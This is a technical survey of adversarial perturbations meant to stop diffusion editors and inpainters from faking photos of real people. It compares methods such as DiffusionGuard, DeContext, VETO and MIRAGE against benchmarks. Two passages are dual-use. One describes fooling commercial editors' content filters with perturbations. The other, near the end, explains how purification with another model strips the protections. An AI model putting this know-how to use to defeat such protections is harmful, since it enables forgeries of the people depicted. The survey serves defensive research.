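Write $C_\ell(x,y)$ for the output of the denoiser's $\ell$-th cross-attention layer, where the text meets the image, when the model processes image $x$ with prompt $y$. Let $y^*$ be the target prompt, "tiger", and $x^*$ a picture generated from it. The pattern minimises

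$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\sum_{\ell}\left(\|C_\ell(x+\delta,y^*) - C_\ell(x^*,y^*)\|_2^2 \;-\; \|C_\ell(x+\delta,y) - C_\ell(x,y)\|_2^2\right)$$

Lowering the first term makes a perturbed photograph respond to the word "tiger" as a real tiger picture would. The second term is subtracted, so raising it changes the photograph's response to its own description. The average covers 10,000 pictures and captions from LAION, a large public collection, so the pattern can't depend much on any one picture or prompt.

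The tests used 500 generated pictures of ten kinds of object, each with one prompt that changes the object and one that changes the background. None of the pictures or prompts came from the training set. The universal pattern had a budget of 10/255, and the image-specific methods had 16/255.

| Measure | Clean | Universal | PhotoGuard, encoder | PhotoGuard, diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS between edits, SD 1.5 | – | 0.606 | 0.584 | 0.552 |
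| CLIP similarity to original, SD 1.5 | 0.744 | 0.673 | 0.677 | 0.662 |
| LPIPS between edits, InstructPix2Pix | – | 0.527 | 0.509 | 0.533 |
| CLIP similarity to original, InstructPix2Pix | 0.810 | 0.729 | 0.774 | 0.788 |

All the perturbations were made with Stable Diffusion 1.5, so the InstructPix2Pix rows measure transfer, though to an editor built on the same model family. Surprisingly, a fixed pattern worked about as well as perturbations made for each image. This also held on real photographs, where the universal pattern and the encoder attack performed about equally on both editors. A version trained on scrambled jigsaw images instead of real pictures was only somewhat weaker.

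These metrics all measure difference or similarity, and nobody judged whether the edits had failed. The selected examples are more persuasive than the numbers. In one, an edit of a bus produced an unrelated human figure, because the pattern used in those examples represented the footballer Ronaldo. The claim that the pattern is also harder to see holds against PhotoGuard but not against Semantic Attack, an image-specific method that distorted photographs less despite its larger budget. If many photographs share a pattern, an attacker who works it out can subtract it from all of them. The developers try to prevent this by producing many different patterns for the same target.

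### Why older protections weaken on diffusion transformers

InstructPix2Pix and Stable Diffusion 1.5 use a U-Net, a network that processes the latent as a grid, whereas FLUX.1 Kontext is a transformer. Shen and colleagues tried to protect photographs from Kontext by raising its training loss, applying AdvDM's approach to flow matching. The edits were blurred and strangely lit, but the faces stayed clear. The average face similarity between original and edit fell only from 0.78 to 0.60, where 1 means the same face.

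The loss is probably a poor target because it adds up errors of every kind. An overall shift in brightness raises it considerably without changing anything that identifies a person. The new image's tokens can also attend to the photograph's tokens in every block and at every denoising step, so a detail that doesn't get through in one block may reach the image through another.

Shen and colleagues checked that the photograph influences the output through attention by removing the attention from the new image's tokens to the photograph's tokens while Kontext was running. The person disappeared from the output, which then depended only on the prompt.

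But their claim that protections designed for U-Nets are useless on these editors is too strong. The older methods in their comparison mostly ran with DreamBooth, which fine-tunes a model on several photographs of a person, so those results are little evidence about Kontext. AdvDM did well on Stable Diffusion 3, which is also a transformer. Grebe and colleagues recomputed PhotoGuard's encoder attack for FLUX.2 and found that, at a budget of 12/255, it cut the success rate of edits within a scene, as judged by people, from 89 to 11 per cent.

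The encoder attack was much weaker on FIBO-Edit, where 59 per cent of such edits succeeded even at 32/255. Before editing, FIBO-Edit uses a vision-language model to write a detailed description of the photograph. Grebe and colleagues suggest that this description helps the later blocks find details in the photograph. An attack on the latent doesn't target the description, and Qwen-Image's two encoders were likely to cause the same difficulty.

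What carries over therefore depends on the editor and on whether the owner recomputes the perturbation for it.

### DeContext: cutting the link to the photograph

DeContext does with pixels what Shen and colleagues first did by hand, reducing the attention that the new image pays to the photograph. An attention weight $A_{qk}$ is the share of its information that token $q$ takes from token $k$, and each token's weights add up to 1. The share that token $q$ takes from the whole photograph is

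$$r_q = \sum_{k \in C} A_{qk}$$

where $C$ is the set of tokens in the photograph. Let $Q$ be the set of tokens in the new image, and $r$ the average of $r_q$ over all of $Q$, over the chosen transformer blocks and over the parallel attention calculations within each block. DeContext maximises $1 - r$.

It handles the unknown instruction by sampling one of 60 editing prompts each round, along with new random noise and a timestep from the very start of denoising, when the photograph matters most. Targeting the first 25 of Kontext's later, single-stream blocks lowered the face match to 0.13, while targeting all of its earlier, double-stream blocks lowered it only to 0.52.

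Shen and colleagues tested DeContext on 50 people from each of two face collections, using prompts that were not in the pool of 60. These are average face matches on CelebA-HQ pictures.

| Instruction to FLUX.1 Kontext | Unprotected | DeContext |
|---|---|---|
| A photo of this person | 0.79 | 0.12 |
| Make the person very angry | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| Add glasses | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| Smoky eye make-up | 0.75 | 0.21 |
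| Looking at the mirror | 0.72 | 0.36 |

Results were similar on Step1X-Edit, another transformer editor, but Shen and colleagues recomputed the perturbations for it, so this didn't test whether perturbations transfer between editors. The perturbation budget was also large, at 0.1, or about 25/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Halving it raised the face match for the first instruction to 0.36.

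### VETO: making attention unselective

Grebe and colleagues argue that reducing attention leaves a weakness, because whatever attention remains may still go to the most informative parts of the photograph. Their method, VETO, spreads the attention out instead. It maximises

$$H(Q \to C) + H(C \to Q), \qquad H(S \to T) = \sum_{q \in S,\; k \in T} A_{qk}\log\frac{1}{A_{qk}}$$

where $S$ and $T$ stand for either set of tokens and $H$ is an entropy, which is high when many tokens receive a little attention each. Take one token of the new image that gives half its attention to a photograph of 1,024 tokens. If that half all goes to one token, the entropy is 0.35. Spread evenly, it is 3.81. If the photograph receives no attention, the entropy is zero. VETO therefore tends to preserve attention to the photograph while making it useless for finding a particular eye or collar, almost the opposite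 of DeContext.

VETO leaves the prompt empty, so it doesn't have to guess the instruction. The optimisation also needs a partly finished image. DeContext uses pure noise for this, while VETO uses a noisy copy of the protected photograph so that the gradient can reach the pixels through that copy.

Grebe and colleagues built VetoBench, which has 150 cases of edits within the original scene and 150 of edits that move a person or object into a new scene. The cases cover ordinary edits, defamation and graphic violence, and all the source pictures are synthetic. For each method, they chose the budget that best balanced edit success and visible distortion. The table gives the percentage of edits that people judged successful, so lower percentages mean better protection.

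| Protection | FLUX.2 budget | Same scene | New scene | FIBO-Edit budget | Same scene | New scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 89.3 | 88.7 | – | 86.0 | 58.7 |
| PhotoGuard, encoder | 12/255 | 11.3 | 7.3 | 32/255 | 59.3 | 41.3 |
| EditShield | 8/255 | 13.3 | 6.0 | 32/255 | 38.0 | 29.3 |
| DeContext | 32/255 | 38.0 | 50.7 | 16/255 | 20.0 | 34.7 |
| VETO | 4/255 | 0.7 | 7.3 | 12/255 | 12.7 | 16.7 |

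This is the strongest evidence for any protection against a current open editor, because the test used human judges, an unprotected baseline and instructions that VETO never used. VETO's advantage on FLUX.2 is largely that its changes to the photograph are fainter. EditShield stopped slightly more of the new-scene edits, but with about three times the visible distortion, as measured by LPIPS.

DeContext may work better than these figures suggest, because every method got 100 rounds of optimisation, whereas Shen and colleagues had used 800. In a smaller test on 30 pictures, 800 rounds at 32/255 cut the success rate of FLUX.2 edits to DeContext-protected pictures from 40 to 6.7 per cent, but more than doubled the distortion. The 800 rounds took 22.5 minutes per picture on a data-centre graphics card, compared with about nine minutes for VETO.

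VETO's success on FLUX.2 depends more on the route the gradient takes than on the entropy objective. When Grebe and colleagues replaced the entropy objective with DeContext's and changed nothing else, edit success rose by only 5 points. When they kept the entropy objective but passed the gradient through the photograph's own tokens instead of the noisy copy, edit success rose by nearly 19 points. On FIBO-Edit, the objective mattered far more than the gradient's route.

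Perturbations made for one compressed version of FLUX.2 also protected photographs from four related models: the full-precision model, a faster version, a version fine-tuned for a painting style and the smaller FLUX.2-klein. Edits with these models succeeded 1.3 to 6 per cent of the time. To protect a photograph from an unrelated editor, the owner has to include that editor when computing the perturbation. A perturbation computed jointly for FLUX.2 and FIBO-Edit at 12/255 reduced the edit success rate to 1.7 per cent for FLUX.2 and 7.7 per cent for FIBO-Edit.

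### Commercial services

*VETO* studies open editors that people can run themselves. Its main tests include no commercial service, although its full title contains the words "Frontier AI Editing". Shen and colleagues leave black-box protection to future work.

*MIRAGE* reports a June 2026 test of protective perturbations on three commercial editors, GPT-Image-2, Gemini 3.1 Flash Image and Grok Imagine. It computed the perturbations on a local editor, FLUX.2-klein, at a budget of 16/255, using both versions of PhotoGuard and two methods meant to transfer better, BlurGuard and TDAE. The main comparison used 148 pictures. The protections worked on FLUX.2-klein, but the commercial editors mostly carried out the edits and returned high-quality pictures. In some of the few apparent successes, the editor returned a good picture that didn't follow the instruction, which can also happen with an unprotected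 photograph.

Computing a perturbation directly against a closed service is impractical. Without gradients, it takes thousands of trial edits, at an estimated cost of over 50 dollars and many hours per photograph.

*MIRAGE*'s own method targets the service's content filter rather than the editing model. It perturbs the photograph so that a range of public image encoders and moderation models place it close to forbidden content, mostly sexual images. The filter checks the photograph before editing begins, so it refuses the request whatever the instruction. More than 88 per cent of requests failed on each of the three services, and nearly all did on GPT-Image.

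A refusal is also the clearest kind of failed edit, since there is no picture to judge. But the method protects a photograph only when the editor uses a filter. Grebe and colleagues designed VETO to protect against someone running an open model at home without one. An owner worried about both cases would need a single perturbation that provides both kinds of protection, which neither team has tested.

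## Protecting photographs from mask-guided inpainting

The user of an inpainting model draws the mask after the owner has published the photograph, and may keep only the face. The owner therefore needs a perturbation that works from a small part of the picture, without knowing exactly where that part will end. Against Stable Diffusion inpainters, protections computed for the face spoil edits more than older protections that cover the whole picture. However, the face protections often lose more than half of their measured effect when the user's mask differs from the one the owner used, and much of their advantage over the older protections when the user switches to another model.

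### Why the mask is likely to be small

A forger has good reason to keep as little of the original photograph as possible. Choi and colleagues inpainted one portrait seven times, asking for a man in a hospital each time, and kept the area under a mask of a different size. The two masks larger than the head also kept some of the dark background, which the inpainter extended into an empty entrance to a dark hallway. The smaller masks gave varied results, including a hospital ward. The smallest masks therefore give a forger the most freedom, and they also remove the most perturbation.

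An owner can compute the perturbation for the face alone, so that it doesn't rely on changes elsewhere that the mask will remove.

### DiffusionGuard's objective

DiffusionGuard, Choi and colleagues' protection, targets only the first denoising step, because facial detail already appears there in inpainters. It maximises the size of the noise that the denoiser predicts at that step:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \eta}\ \|\hat{\epsilon}\|_2^2, \qquad \hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta\big(z_T,\, T,\, M,\, (x+\delta)\odot M\big)$$

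Here $z_T$ is pure noise, and $M$ is 1 on the kept region and 0 elsewhere. The prompt is empty so that the perturbation doesn't depend on a particular request.

Choi and colleagues justify this objective mainly by experiment, but one can also see why it should work. AdvDM raises the error of the prediction, which at this step expands to

$$\|\hat{\epsilon}-\epsilon\|_2^2 = \|\hat{\epsilon}\|_2^2 - 2\langle\hat{\epsilon},\epsilon\rangle + \|\epsilon\|_2^2$$

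The perturbation can't change the last term, which depends only on the random noise $\epsilon$. DiffusionGuard keeps the first term and drops the middle one, which depends on the particular noise drawn. A large enough prediction must still be wrong, because its error is at least $\|\hat{\epsilon}\|_2 - \|\epsilon\|_2$. For a 512 by 512 photograph, the noise is 16,384 random numbers with variance one, so its length is close to 128. A prediction of length 200 would be off by at least about 72, whatever the noise was.

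An error at this step also has a large effect on the picture. If the noisy latent is a mixture $a_T z + b_T \epsilon$ of picture and noise, the picture implied by a prediction is

$$\hat{z} = \frac{z_T - b_T\,\hat{\epsilon}}{a_T}$$

At the first step almost everything is noise, so $a_T$ is close to zero, and dividing by it magnifies the error.

Each round of DiffusionGuard's computation calls the denoiser only once. On unseen masks, DiffusionGuard changed the edits about as much in 11 seconds as PhotoGuard's diffusion attack did in 90. When Choi and colleagues used the same fixed mask for all three losses, DiffusionGuard's loss also beat PhotoGuard's and AdvDM's on most measures.

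### Averaging over smaller masks

A perturbation computed for one mask can depend on the exact position of its edge. To prevent this, DiffusionGuard draws a new mask in every round and maximises the average:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \eta}\ \mathbb{E}_{M \sim \mathcal{A}(M_{\text{tr}})}\left[\|\hat{\epsilon}\|_2^2\right]$$

The procedure $\mathcal{A}$ makes random variants of the owner's mask, $M_{\text{tr}}$. It traces the mask's outline, shifts each point by a random amount and smooths the shifts so that the new outline looks hand-drawn. It moves any point that lands outside the original mask back to the original outline, so the variants are never larger than the original. Khachaturov and colleagues averaged over random rectangles in 2021, whereas DiffusionGuard's variants all cover roughly the same face.

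The averaging made little difference on the mask used for the computation but a clear difference on others. The protection also worked on larger masks. When Choi and colleagues enlarged two masks per picture until they were on average 26 per cent bigger than the owner's, DiffusionGuard still did best on most measures. However, its lead over the whole-picture protections was small, and two of them beat PhotoGuard. This is to be expected, since a larger kept region retains more of a whole-picture perturbation but no more of one confined to the face.

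Edits inside the face are a different problem because the mask removes part of the perturbed area. On a single portrait, Choi and colleagues computed separate perturbations for the eyes and forehead, the rest of the face and the neck, then combined them. The combined perturbation protected about as well as an ordinary DiffusionGuard perturbation against edits to the eyes and mouth, and somewhat worse against edits to the neck.

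### Results on seen and unseen masks

Choi and colleagues built the benchmark InpaintGuardBench from 42 pictures: 32 of celebrities, five of animals and five of objects. Each picture has five masks. A segmentation model drew the first, which served as the owner's mask, and people drew the other four with a circular brush or simple shapes. With ten prompts per picture, such as "a man in a hospital", this gives 2,100 edits, 1,680 of them with unseen masks. Every protection had a budget of 16/255 and 90 seconds of computing time.

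Their main measure of whether an edit followed the prompt is CLIP directional similarity. CLIP is a pair of networks that represent pictures and texts as vectors in a shared space. The measure compares two changes in that space, one from the original picture to the edited one and the other from a caption of the original to the prompt:

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{image}}\cdot\Delta_{\text{text}}}{\|\Delta_{\text{image}}\|_2\,\|\Delta_{\text{text}}\|_2}$$

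The score is high if the picture changed in the direction the prompt describes. Successful edits usually score far below the maximum of 100, which would mean perfect agreement. Edits of unprotected photographs averaged 24.40 with the seen masks and 24.29 with the unseen ones, and these averages are the baseline for measuring any drop in the score.

The table shows how much this score fell and the PSNR between edits of protected and unprotected photographs. A lower PSNR means the protection changed the edit more.

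| Protection | Perturbed area | Fall, seen masks | Fall, unseen masks | PSNR, unseen masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionGuard | Sensitive region | 5.45 | 2.45 | 13.19 |
| PhotoGuard, diffusion | Sensitive region | 3.23 | 0.99 | 14.53 |
| Score distillation | Whole picture | 0.98 | 0.44 | 14.32 |
| Mist | Whole picture | 0.15 | 0.36 | 14.51 |
| AdvDM | Whole picture | 0.63 | 0.02 | 13.37 |

The last three protections don't use a mask in their computation, so their two columns differ only in the shape of the test masks.

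DiffusionGuard loses 55 per cent of its effect when the mask is unseen, and PhotoGuard loses 69 per cent. On unseen masks, DiffusionGuard still lowers the score by about 10 per cent compared with no protection, and PhotoGuard lowers it by 4 per cent. The mask-free protections have almost no effect.

AdvDM's results show why the choice of measure matters. By PSNR, it changed the edits nearly as much as DiffusionGuard did, but the edits still matched the prompts as well as edits of unprotected photographs did. Someone who asked for a hospital probably got a different hospital than they would have without protection, which is good enough for a forger who only needs the celebrity's face in a believable one.

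It is still hard to tell from a fall of 2.45 points how many forgeries would fail. The measure concerns meaning, so it may miss visible seams or badly matched lighting that would expose a fake. On unseen masks, DiffusionGuard ranked first by a wide margin under ImageReward, a model trained on human preferences that also takes image quality into account. Edits of photographs protected with Mist or score distillation scored slightly higher than edits of unprotected ones.

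For each of the 2,100 cases, five human raters also chose the better of two edits, one of a photograph protected by DiffusionGuard and one of the same photograph protected by PhotoGuard. A method won when raters preferred the edit of the photograph protected by the other method. DiffusionGuard's win rate was about 17 per cent higher, but nobody recorded how many edits would have fooled a viewer. Grebe and colleagues' tests on mask-free editors were more useful because people judged whether each edit had succeeded or failed.

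DiffusionGuard also needs a smaller perturbation than PhotoGuard to give similar protection. On unseen masks, edits of photographs protected by DiffusionGuard at 4/255 scored 23.16, slightly lower than the 23.30 for PhotoGuard at 16/255. An owner could therefore publish a cleaner photograph, although the protection at 4/255 is slight.

The loss also works without a mask. Choi and colleagues recomputed the perturbations for InstructPix2Pix, and DiffusionGuard had the lowest directional similarity, at 14.07, compared with 15.02 for PhotoGuard and 25.21 for score distillation. Score distillation changed the pictures far more, with a PSNR of 11.50 against 17.42. Choi and colleagues give no score for unprotected photographs in this test, so the results show only how the methods rank.

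### Attention and internal features as targets

Several later protections disturb the denoiser's internal calculations instead of its output. *Structure Disruption* targets self-attention, the layers in which each location of the latent draws information from the others. Such a layer computes three vectors for every location, a query, a key and a value, and combines them as

$$\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

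where $d$ is the length of each query. Comparing one location's query with all the keys gives the weights, and the weighted sum of the values is the information that location receives. A wrong query therefore makes a location draw on the wrong parts of the picture. The perturbation moves the queries away from their original values at the first denoising step:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \eta}\ \sum_{\ell}\left\|Q_\ell(x+\delta) - Q_\ell(x)\right\|$$

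The sum runs over the self-attention layers $\ell$. The idea is that these layers establish outlines, so damaging them early prevents a coherent picture from forming later. In the paper's attention maps for a protected photograph, self-attention largely stops following the subject's outline, and the attention for the word "dog" no longer matches the dog.

*Structure Disruption* describes inpainters as producing outlines first and details later, like other diffusion models, whereas Choi and colleagues saw facial detail after one step. Both could be partly right, because the inpainter can copy the kept face at once while the new background takes shape gradually. The first step is a reasonable target on either account.

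AdvPaint, a 2025 protection method, disturbs more of the attention calculation. According to *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection*, it changes the queries, keys and values in self-attention and the queries in cross-attention, which connects the prompt to the image. It should therefore interfere with both how the new background fits the face and how the prompt guides the background.

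DDD, from 2024, moves the photograph's latent representation away from its semantic centre, an average meant to capture what the picture is about. It first finds a text representation that matches the photograph, which takes extra computation. When each method ran for 300 rounds, DDD took 2 minutes 33 seconds per picture and Structure Disruption took 1 minute 29 seconds.

Guo, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Inpainting*, go furthest in this direction. Their protection collects the output of every block of the denoiser's U-Net into one long feature vector $F$. It first computes the average $\bar{F}$ for the clean photograph over many random starting noises, then moves the protected photograph's features away from it:

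$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \eta}\ \left\|F(x+\delta) - \bar{F}\right\|_2^2$$

Features from different depths carry both fine patterns and broader meaning. In the paper's tests, removing either the early or the late blocks weakened the protection.

Anti-Inpainting also randomly grows or shrinks the mask's whole outline by a few pixels. Guo and colleagues argue that DiffusionGuard's irregular shrinking can cut away so much of a face that the mask no longer represents one. The owner doesn't know the starting noise either, and a perturbation may ruin the edit for one starting noise but barely affect it for another. In each round, Anti-Inpainting measures how far the features have already moved, discards starting noises for which they have moved far enough, and tries to work on those for which the protection is still weak.

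### Comparisons on new masks

Each paper ranks its own method first on most measures, so their agreement about the other methods is more informative. *Structure Disruption* has the advantage of a control that uses random noise instead of a computed perturbation. Its tests used the Stable Diffusion 2 inpainter and 100 ordinary photographs of animals and objects. The table shows how far the CLIP score, a simple measure of how well the edit matches the prompt, fell below the score with random noise. The random-noise score was about 30.4 for both kinds of mask.

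| Protection | Seen masks | Unseen masks |
|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard, diffusion | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| DiffusionGuard | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| DDD | 2.42 | 0.77 |
| Structure Disruption | 2.95 | 1.29 |

Even the best method loses more than half of its effect on unseen masks. DDD ranks second on all seven measures, and the paper's claim that it "fails completely" on these masks describes only one pictured example.

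DiffusionGuard does surprisingly badly here, though the conditions were unfavourable. Every method ran for 300 rounds, while its developers recommend 800. DiffusionGuard was also designed for a limit on the largest change per pixel, but the experimenters limited the total size of the perturbation for all methods. The unseen masks should have suited it, since the experimenters made them with a mask-variation method from Choi and colleagues, and it did lose less of its effect on them than DDD or Structure Disruption did.

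Guo and colleagues used hand-drawn masks from InpaintGuardBench, the usual budget of 16/255 and 800 rounds for every method. They also tested a user who tries five times with different starting noise and keeps the best forgery. The table gives the LPIPS distance between edits of protected and unprotected photographs.

| Protection | One attempt | Best of five | One attempt, Stable Diffusion 2.0 |
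|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDM | 0.402 | 0.305 | 0.398 |
| PhotoGuard | 0.404 | 0.297 | 0.397 |
| Mist | 0.481 | 0.339 | 0.482 |
| DDD | 0.520 | 0.201 | 0.503 |
| DiffusionGuard | 0.576 | 0.434 | 0.550 |
| Anti-Inpainting | 0.595 | 0.408 | 0.565 |

With a single attempt, Anti-Inpainting is only slightly ahead of DiffusionGuard, which ranks first on ImageReward. Allowing five attempts weakens every protection. DDD falls below AdvDM and PhotoGuard and loses nearly all its advantage over doing nothing special. A forger can retry with almost no effort, so the middle column is closer to real use than the first.

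Anti-Inpainting's special treatment of starting noise shows no clear benefit in that column, where DiffusionGuard has the higher distance. Guo and colleagues report a much better result for Anti-Inpainting on 100 celebrity portraits from CelebA-HQ with twenty attempts, where it was best on every measure. But the similarity between faces fell from 0.744 with one attempt to 0.476 with the best of twenty. Choosing the best forgery should make the face easier to recognise, and Guo and colleagues don't explain why the opposite happened.

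Face similarity is also a doubtful measure for an inpainter, since the software may paste the original face back over the output.

### Transfer to other inpainters

The transfer results in the last column of the table are encouraging. Perturbations that Guo and colleagues computed on the Stable Diffusion 1.5 inpainter had almost the same effect on the output of version 2.0, which has the same design but separately trained weights.

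Measures of whether the edit followed the prompt are less favourable. When Choi and colleagues moved their perturbations to the Stable Diffusion 2.0 inpainter, DiffusionGuard's directional similarity on unseen masks was 23.21 and PhotoGuard's was 23.66, which narrowed the gap between them from 1.46 points to 0.45. Score distillation had been far behind on the original model but now had the best score, 22.88, where lower is better. Choi and colleagues describe the transfer as strong, and DiffusionGuard does ruin the edits in their pictured examples, but computing the perturbation for the face no longer gave an advantage on this measure.

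Structure Disruption transferred in the other direction, from version 2 to 1.5, with a similar result. Compared with random noise, it lowered the CLIP score for faces by 3.73 points on version 2 but only 0.86 on version 1.5. The edits still scored worse on PIQE, the measure of visual quality that the paper emphasises. A transferred perturbation may somewhat help an owner who needs forgeries to look bad, but it does much less to stop the inpainter from drawing the requested scene.

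Choi and colleagues leave advanced closed editors, such as DALL-E 3, to later work.

### A whole-picture pattern on FLUX

The universal pattern of February 2026 is a harder test of the idea that protection from inpainting requires a mask. Its developers computed the pattern on an ordinary image-to-image model, without masks or an inpainter. They compared it with three protections made for inpainting: DiffusionGuard, AdvPaint and DiffVax, which uses a trained network to produce a perturbation for each photograph in one pass. The LPIPS distances below are for the photographs from Choi and colleagues' benchmark.

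| Protection | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 2.0 | FLUX |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionGuard | 0.553 | 0.516 | 0.351 |
| AdvPaint | 0.664 | 0.621 | 0.468 |
| DiffVax | 0.493 | 0.471 | 0.409 |
| Universal pattern | 0.555 | 0.542 | 0.536 |

AdvPaint was clearly the strongest on the two Stable Diffusion inpainters. The universal pattern matched DiffusionGuard on the first of these, although DiffusionGuard had the advantage of being computed on that inpainter. On FLUX, a transformer, the three specialised protections lost between 17 and 37 per cent of their distance, while the universal pattern lost 3 per cent. The universal pattern had the highest distance on FLUX and did best on two of the four other measures. The protections ranked in the same order on FLUX in a second test, on 30 generated pictures.

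The pattern may transfer well because it can't depend on fine details of one photograph or mask. A perturbation computed for a single face on a single model can exploit quirks that FLUX doesn't share.

These results are consistent with Choi and colleagues' finding that mask-free protections leave edits faithful to the prompt. The universal pattern's developers measured only how much the edits changed, and AdvDM had also changed edits considerably while still giving the user the requested scene. Without a control, it is also unclear how much of the change the pattern caused. In *Structure Disruption*, random noise produced an LPIPS distance of 0.447 on faces with the Stable Diffusion 2 inpainter. The photographs and budgets differed, so one can't subtract that figure from the universal pattern's 0.542, but any noise would probably produce some of that distance.

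The comparison weakens the broader claim that a perturbation must account for masks to affect an inpainter. It also suggests that fitting a perturbation closely to a face and a model makes it less effective when the user chooses a different model. To find out whether the universal pattern prevents forgeries, researchers would have to measure directional similarity, or ask people whether the edits succeeded, on the same benchmark.

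### Blocking only some edits

All of these protections try to spoil every edit, including harmless ones that the owner might want to allow. *TarPro* (2025) instead targets malicious edits, using a constraint meant to disrupt only malicious content and leave ordinary editing possible.

Zeng and colleagues tried a related idea with AdvI2I, their steering attack. They embedded the concept "wearing clothes" in the photographs instead of an unsafe concept, so that an altered photograph in effect adds clothes to a request for nudity. Explicit prompts succeeded in 96.5 per cent of cases with unaltered photographs and 24.5 per cent with altered ones.

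This result is easier to interpret than a change in LPIPS because it counts how often the unwanted edit happened with and without protection. But 24.5 per cent of requests succeeded despite protection, and a malicious user can repeat them. If attempts were independent, five would produce at least one success about three times out of four. Attempts on the same photograph are probably not independent, so the true figure could be lower.

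Visibility may be a larger obstacle. If the protective version needs changes as large as those in AdvI2I's attacks, few owners would accept it.

The owner also has to predict the kind of abuse. A photograph altered to make an inpainter add clothes offers no obvious protection against a faked arrest photo, since that forger wants the person clothed anyway. Protection against fake nudity covers one of the most harmful uses. A forger can request nudity with any mask, so here the owner may find it easier to predict the edit than the mask's outline.

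## How image protection fails after release

The owner of a photograph can't change its perturbation after publication, so protection depends on what other people do with their copies. In a test of 2,100 inpainting edits, reconstructing the photographs with another model undid most of the effect of six protections, while ordinary compression undid less. It is not known how many people who misuse photographs would use either method.

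### The user moves last

With $F$ again standing for the editor and $g$ for any processing before the edit, let $D$ measure how badly the edit fails. Against a user who looks for the best combination, the protection is only as good as its weakest case:

$$\min_{F,\,g}\ D\big(F(g(x+\delta))\big)$$

A new editor or a new kind of processing can lower this minimum but can't raise it, because people can still use the old ones. Repeated attempts can lower it further.

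The perturbation budget also limits protection. The published photograph must look nearly the same as the original, so it still contains what a person needs to recognise the scene. A model that responds to pictures more like people do could therefore recover something close to the original.

In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied protections against style mimicry, in which someone uses an image model to copy an artist's style. They found that low-effort, off-the-shelf methods greatly weakened popular protection tools, and a user study supported this finding. They conclude that no tool based on adversarial perturbations can reliably protect artists, and they call for non-technological solutions.

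An owner can't count on a fixed perturbation to protect an image from a determined user. Tests of particular tools can't establish this alone, but the timing supports it, because the owner must choose the perturbation before releasing the image, while the user can wait for a way to defeat it. This argument doesn't show how often less determined users will fail, so it is strongest where a single successful edit does the harm, as with a fake picture of a particular person.

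The developers of Glaze, a tool that perturbs artworks to prevent mimicry, replied that version 2.1 protects better than earlier versions and that the attack's effect varies considerably between styles and artists. Even if both points are true, an artist can't apply version 2.1 to copies that other people have already saved.

### From artists' styles to photographs

The arguments against style protection might not apply to editing. Someone mimicking a style trains a model on several works and needs only what they have in common, so a small error in reconstructing one of them matters little. Someone faking a photograph needs a particular face, and a reconstruction that changes the face spoils the forgery. But editing requires no training, so a failed attempt takes little time or effort to repeat.

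Zhao, Zhai and colleagues tested both uses in *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026). For style, they trained models on works by three artists and had a classifier identify the genre of the generated pictures. When the works were protected at a budget of 8/255, the classifier was right for 1 to 17 per cent of the pictures, depending on the protection. After purification, it was right for at least 97 per cent, compared with nearly 100 per cent for unprotected works.

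Purification here means reconstructing the picture with another model, which keeps the scene and treats the perturbation as noise to remove. Zhao and colleagues trained their purifiers on public pictures, without protected photographs or knowledge of how the protections work.

The reconstructions were also fairly faithful. Their LPIPS distance from the original photographs was 0.11 to 0.30, depending on the protection, compared with 0.26 to 0.46 for the protected photographs. A forger would therefore usually start from a picture closer to the original than the one the owner published. Nobody measured whether the faces still matched, so small changes to a person's face could have gone unnoticed.

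### Edits before and after purification

Zhao and colleagues tested editing on the benchmark that Choi and colleagues built for DiffusionGuard. They computed six protections against the Stable Diffusion 1.5 inpainter at a budget of 16/255, then edited the photographs with the same inpainter (matched) and with the version 2.0 inpainter (mismatched).

The table shows results for their strongest purifier, which differs in design from both inpainters. PSNR compares each edit with the same edit of the clean photograph, so a higher value means less of the protection's effect remains. ImageReward, the model trained on human preferences, scores the edit without this comparison, and a higher score is better for the forger.

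| Protection | PSNR, SD 1.5, before | After | PSNR, SD 2.0, before | After | ImageReward, SD 1.5, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDM | 15.70 | 18.53 | 15.09 | 18.31 | 0.031 | 0.129 |
| AdvPaint | 13.83 | 19.35 | 13.87 | 18.97 | −0.213 | 0.054 |
| DiffusionGuard | 15.24 | 19.32 | 15.32 | 19.12 | −0.455 | 0.054 |
| Mist | 14.57 | 17.87 | 14.18 | 17.52 | −0.244 | 0.048 |
| PhotoGuard, encoder | 14.66 | 17.52 | 14.20 | 17.16 | −0.248 | 0.015 |
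| Score distillation | 16.03 | 19.14 | 15.66 | 18.88 | −0.033 | 0.061 |
| None | – | 19.58 | – | 19.28 | 0.107 | 0.063 |

The last row is a control that many protection studies lack. Reconstruction slightly changes any photograph, so even a clean one is edited somewhat differently afterwards, and 19.58 decibels is about the best that purification could achieve on version 1.5. AdvPaint and DiffusionGuard, both designed for inpainting, are within 0.3 decibels of that after purification, so almost none of their effect remains.

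PhotoGuard, Mist and AdvDM keep more of their effect after purification than the other three protections, and they also distort the published photograph most. An owner can apparently gain some resistance to purification by accepting a worse picture. When Zhao and colleagues halved the perturbation budget to 8/255, the purified edits scored between 19.38 and 19.68 for all six protections, no different from the control. At that budget, the argument about artists' styles does hold for inpainting.

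The ImageReward scores suggest that edits of the purified photographs were usable as well as similar. But nobody judged the edits by eye, so the number of convincing forgeries is unknown.

Purification doesn't depend on the mask or the prompt, so one reconstruction of a picture can be used for all 50 of its edits in the benchmark. The reconstruction took about a minute on a consumer graphics card.

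### How different does the other model have to be?

Switching from one Stable Diffusion inpainter to the other made little difference. Before purification, the PSNR differed by at most about 0.6 decibels, and for four of the six protections the edits were further from the clean ones on version 2.0, the model the owner hadn't used. But DiffusionGuard lowered the ImageReward score by 0.56 on version 1.5 and by only 0.38 on version 2.0. Two versions of the same inpainter are a mild test of model mismatch, and most of the evidence for the paper's broader claim comes from the purifier.

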